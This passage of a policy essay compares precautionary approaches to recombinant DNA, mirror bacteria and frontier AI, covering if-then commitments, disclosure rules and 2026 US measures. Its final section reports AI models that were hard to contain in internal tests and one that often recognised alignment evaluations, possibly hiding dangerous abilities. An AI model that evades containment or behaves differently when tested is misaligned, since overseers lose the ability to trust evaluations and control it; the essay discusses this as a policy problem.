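Some measures are useful even if the risk that prompted them turns out not to be real. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check each order for the genes of dangerous germs. In 2026 the heads of major AI companies signed an open letter asking Congress to make such checks compulsory, according to the newsletter GCBR Organization Updates (2026). AI may make it easier to build biological weapons, but the checks would also hinder people who don't need AI's help, so little of the money spent on them would be wasted if the fear about AI proved wrong. However, a general measure can miss a specific danger, as DNA screening does nothing about an AI system that escapes control. Governments may also choose such measures because they are painless, and then treat the problem as solved.

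Other policies produce evidence, for instance by requiring companies to test their products and report accidents. This improves the estimate of *p*, but it helps only if the evidence can arrive before the harm and could change the decision. It also fails if the people who collect the evidence benefit from hiding bad news.

In a triggered commitment, people state in advance what they will do if they find a particular thing. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted one for swine flu, in which the vaccine would be stockpiled and injections would begin only after a second outbreak. People who think a danger is imaginary can easily accept such a plan because they never expect to carry it out. But the plan works only if somebody notices the finding in time and the people who made the commitment keep it.

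A restriction can also have an expiry date, so that anyone who wants to keep it has to argue for it again. An expiry date might have helped with the American warning on saccharin, which lasted 23 years. But the restriction may expire before the evidence comes in, or legislators may renew it out of habit. In 2001 the US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

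A staged plan also has to specify whether an activity is legal until somebody proves it dangerous or illegal until somebody proves it safe, because that rule will apply for as long as the evidence is missing. Biologists have twice recommended stopping the activity first.

### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Colleagues asked him what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and he postponed the experiment. Two years later, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed a fairly simple way to put foreign genes into bacteria, which many laboratories would soon be able to use.

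In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. Berg and his colleagues admitted that there was very little evidence of danger. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

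In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with graded rules. The more dangerous an experiment might be, the more containment it needed, from ordinary good practice up to sealed laboratories. Researchers would also use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and would forgo a few experiments entirely. The meeting was less orderly than its reputation suggests. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos as saying that the participants didn't start on guidelines until the lawyers mentioned liability. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued rules for the scientists it funded.

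The NIH began to relax the rules within three years, as evidence came in. Tests suggested that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived badly in people and was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed no special containment.

The precautions did hinder some research. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its attempt to clone the human insulin gene to a military laboratory in England, because the American rules required the highest level of containment. The attempt failed. That year Genentech, a new company, produced human insulin in bacteria using chemically synthesized DNA, which was not subject to the strictest rules. James Watson later regretted signing the 1974 letter.

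Watson had a point, since most of the feared danger seems not to have been real. But this false alarm did much less harm than it might have. The pause covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months. Few laboratories could do the work, no company yet had a product to lose, and one agency paid for enough of the research to make its rules effective. The scientists could also start with the safest experiments and use what they learned to show that the rules were too strict.

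### Mirror bacteria

The second case, mirror bacteria, offers no such easy way to learn. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA from "right-handed" units. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. No such organism exists, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, but scientists might eventually build one.

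In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against building mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) explained in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to reversed ones. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many predators might be unable to digest them. Lack of food might not stop them, because bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people. They thought the ability to build mirror bacteria was at least a decade away.

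Some of the scientists who warned against mirror bacteria had earlier wanted to build them. In 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest bold projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. The foundation awarded two grants totalling nearly $4 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). One participant later recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist had been in the room. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, separately began to study the risks. In February 2022 he described them to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he was wrong. Relman then consulted other experts, and in 2023 and 2024 a growing group tried to disprove the risks and failed. Kate Adamala, who had shared one of the 2019 grants, became the first author of the warning.

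Adamala and colleagues recommended a ban on creating mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also wanted to prevent the last steps toward creating one, such as building a complete mirror genome. But they proposed no new limits on making mirror molecules for drugs or on most research into synthetic cells. They suggested studying how immune systems react to mirror molecules, which doesn't require a living mirror cell.

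Calls to prevent mirror life quickly gained support. At a 2025 conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, participants signed an appeal against creating it, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports. UNESCO recommended a precautionary global moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. In 2026 *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, called for "red lines" well before anyone could build such a microbe. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association jointly stated that nobody should ever create such organisms. The British government promised to work on the risk, and scientists and policy experts met again in Singapore in September. These are all statements, promises and funding decisions, which might not stop a laboratory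 with its own money.

Several scientists object that the alarm is premature or overstated. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who makes mirror molecules, told Ornes that mirror organisms lie "far beyond the reach of present-day science". In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Andrew Ellington of the University of Texas said that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones and not survive well. A British roundtable, summarised in the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025), noted that reversed molecules might hide a bacterium from the immune system but also stop it from invading cells. Nobody knows which effect would matter more. George Church of Harvard, who signed the warning, worries more about how little time there may be. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* quotes him as saying that "somebody who is sufficiently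 mischievous" could already start from published work.

The dispute is hard to settle because the decisive experiment would be to create the organism. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study from the research institute RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) therefore reject the usual approach of adjusting the rules as warnings appear. They expect few reliable warnings, and after the first success it might already be impossible to contain the result. They recommend starting now on treaties and laws, because these take longest.

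Doubts about the danger do little to weaken the case for a ban, as a rough calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose giving up mirror bacteria costs $100 million in lost science (25 times the two American grants), an escape would do $10 trillion of damage, and an early ban is 50 percentage points more likely to prevent it than a late one. The timing test then favours the ban if the chance that the danger is real is above about one in 50,000. Ellington would need to be remarkably confident that the danger is not real to put the chance lower than that.

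It is harder to decide how far back from the organism to draw the line. Adamala would draw it at mirror ribosomes, which would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. Zhu wants to develop them because they might produce useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry can. Suppose a ban on mirror ribosomes would cost $50 billion in lost medicine and raise the chance of preventing the disaster by a further ten percentage points. The ban would then be justified only if the probability of the danger were nearly 5% or higher. People's views on where to draw the line don't depend only on their views of the danger. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), Ellington himself said that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Another participant thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk.

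Holding back on mirror bacteria meant giving up little, because nobody could yet build one and the promised benefits were small. Chemists can already make mirror molecules in other ways, though some not yet in large quantities. Few people had staked careers or money on the organism, and several of those who had now oppose creating it. In terms of the Collingridge dilemma, this is the early stage, when a technology is easier to control because nobody depends on it yet. Restraint may become harder if drug companies come to rely on mirror ribosomes.

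### The debate over evidence in AI policy

AI companies already have customers, investors and rivals, so they would lose far more by holding back. This worsens what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and acting too late. The dilemma is much worse for restrictions than for measures to study the risks, such as reporting rules, because those are easy to repeal if they prove unnecessary.

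Casper and colleagues build their case on this difference. They distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from "process" regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They argue that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to hurry with process rules, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

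They also distrust the people who ask for more evidence. They print three such appeals and invite readers to guess the subject of each. The appeals come from a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter against California's AI bill SB 1047. The three are hard to tell apart, which shows how easily an industry can use the language of science to cause delay, but not that any particular appeal is wrong. For example, someone who asked for better evidence against saccharin would have sounded the same and been right.

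Their better argument concerns companies' incentives. Lawyers often advise firms not to write down dangers, because an opponent may use the documents in court. Without a duty to keep records, a company that looks for problems can therefore end up worse off than one that does not. The 15 goals they propose are mostly duties of this kind:

- Governments would set up AI institutes and keep a register of the most advanced models.
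- Developers would describe their models, assess the risks, pay for independent assessments and explain how they plan to reduce the dangers.
- They would also report on how people use their models, their security, their computing power and their procedures for shutting a model down.
- The public would see redacted versions of these documents, and courts could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors.
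- Other rules would require labels on AI-generated content, protect whistleblowers and make companies report serious incidents.

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues found that the European Union fully met nine of the 15 goals, China and South Korea three each, and the United States, Britain and Canada one each. The goals are modest. The one on shutdown, for example, requires developers only to document whether they have a procedure, so a company could comply by reporting that it has none. Casper and colleagues expect public embarrassment and the courts to push companies to do more, but this may work less well on a firm that is short of money or far ahead of its rivals than on one with a reputation to protect.

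Rishi Bommasani's side of the debate has moved closer to this position. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), of which he was a lead writer, counts models, simulations and history as evidence, as well as harms that have already happened. Its example is that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode. That prediction rests on well-tested physics, though, and nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system might escape control. By July 2025 Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors, including Arvind Narayanan, were asking governments to encourage tests before release, require more disclosure, track harms afterwards and protect outside researchers. They also acknowledged that tobacco and oil companies had used doubt to delay action.

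The two sides therefore agree on most of what governments should do first, but they differ on emphasis. Bommasani's group wants to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with a search engine, and is wary of rules that apply only above a certain amount of computing power. Casper and colleagues think such thresholds are good enough for deciding who must file paperwork, since at worst a few companies would fill in forms unnecessarily. Neither side says how much evidence would justify stopping a model.

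California turned part of this agreement into law in September 2025. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, and protect whistleblowers. But companies write their own frameworks and may change them if they publish their reasons.

### If-then commitments

Most of these frameworks contain if-then commitments, which state in advance what a company will do if a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in 2023. Holden Karnofsky, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, set out the idea in general form in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His approach has four steps.

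1. The company names a capability that would make a model dangerous. Karnofsky's main example is the ability to guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction.
2. It tests its models for that capability, often enough to catch it before it does harm.
3. It names the safeguards that such a model would need. For the weapons example, users must have no easy way to get the instructions out of the model, and thieves must not be able to steal it.
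4. If the safeguards are not ready, the company delays releasing the model or, if necessary, stops developing it.

Someone who thinks the danger is decades away can sign this as readily as someone who expects it next year, because they don't have to agree on the date. It also gives the company a reason to develop the safeguards early, since it will lose money if the model is ready before they are.

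Companies have at least sometimes carried out the first three steps. In May 2025 Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent in July 2025, although it had no firm proof that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Both companies chose caution when they were uncertain, which matters because tests rarely give a clear yes or no.

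AI companies were less reliable when their promises became hard to keep. In April 2025, OpenAI gave itself permission to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones. About a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply, so that it no longer covered some kinds of theft by insiders. Elon Musk's company xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final framework and published one in August.

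The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its policy. The old version had promised to stop training more powerful models if the safeguards were not ready. The new one made a delay depend on whether Anthropic was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish safety goals and report regularly on risk. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told *Time* that it made little sense to bind one company while its competitors raced ahead. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, defended the change.

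Kaplan's argument is reasonable for a single company, since a pause by one careful developer may only give the lead to a careless one. But the competition was well known when Anthropic made the promise. The 1974 pause held partly because rival laboratories stopped too and because it was short. An AI company that stops alone may have to wait for a safeguard nobody has invented while its competitors take its customers.

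### The American measures of 2026

Commitments that cover several companies could reduce this problem. On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. (The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence".) On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

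These preparations are useful, and auditors can produce evidence that companies might not volunteer. But the companies may have to hire auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check. The commitments are also voluntary, and hiring an auditor does not settle what a company must do if the auditor finds something alarming.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to restrict AI now instead. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Its defenders can use the argument Kalra and colleagues make about mirror life, that a plan that waits for the first success is useless if that success may be impossible to control.

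The comparison is weaker on lost benefits, because a pause on advanced AI would hold up medical research and products that hundreds of millions of people use, while a ban on mirror bacteria would leave nearly all useful biology alone. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the bill would criminalise AI systems that already exist. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. This is closer to the mirror-life approach, because it forbids one especially dangerous step and leaves most products alone. But AI already writes much of the leading companies' code, so legislators would have to decide how much help from AI counts as self-improvement, a line-drawing problem similar to the one biologists face over the ribosome.

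### How triggers fail

Any plan that waits for a finding can fail because the trigger comes too late. A commitment that applies only when a company releases a model does nothing about a dangerous model that the company uses internally. In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models much more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. A law can also trigger too late. Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress, which leaked in October, under which the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. By then the court might have little time left to act.

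People can also measure the trigger badly. The UK AI Security Institute found that, in 96% of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation. Such awareness makes tests of behaviour less reliable, and also tests of dangerous abilities if a model can hide them. Requiring proof of safety instead of proof of danger, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, helps when a test is inconclusive, but not when it gives a clear but wrong result.

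Finally, people may see that the trigger has been met and ignore it or rewrite the promise. They are most likely to do this when keeping the promise has come to mean giving up a lot, which is also when it matters most. A law is harder to rewrite than a company policy, and if an outside body decides whether the trigger has been met, it has less to lose by saying that it has.

In the earlier example, the staged plan had an expected cost of 6 if the trigger always worked, and acting at once cost 10. If people miss or ignore the trigger with probability *q* when the risk is real, the full harm follows and the staged plan's expected cost rises to 6 + 16*q*. The staged plan is therefore better only if the trigger works more than three times in four. With a 30% chance of failure, its expected cost is 10.8, so acting at once would be better.

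A second trigger can rescue the plan. If either trigger is enough to start the response, and each fails 30% of the time independently, both fail only 9% of the time and the cost falls to about 7.4. Even if each also has a 10% chance of going off when the risk isn't real, the cost is about 9. But the triggers have to be different in kind, such as a laboratory test and a system for reporting accidents. A model that can recognise one laboratory test can probably recognise another, so two such tests would be likely to fail together.
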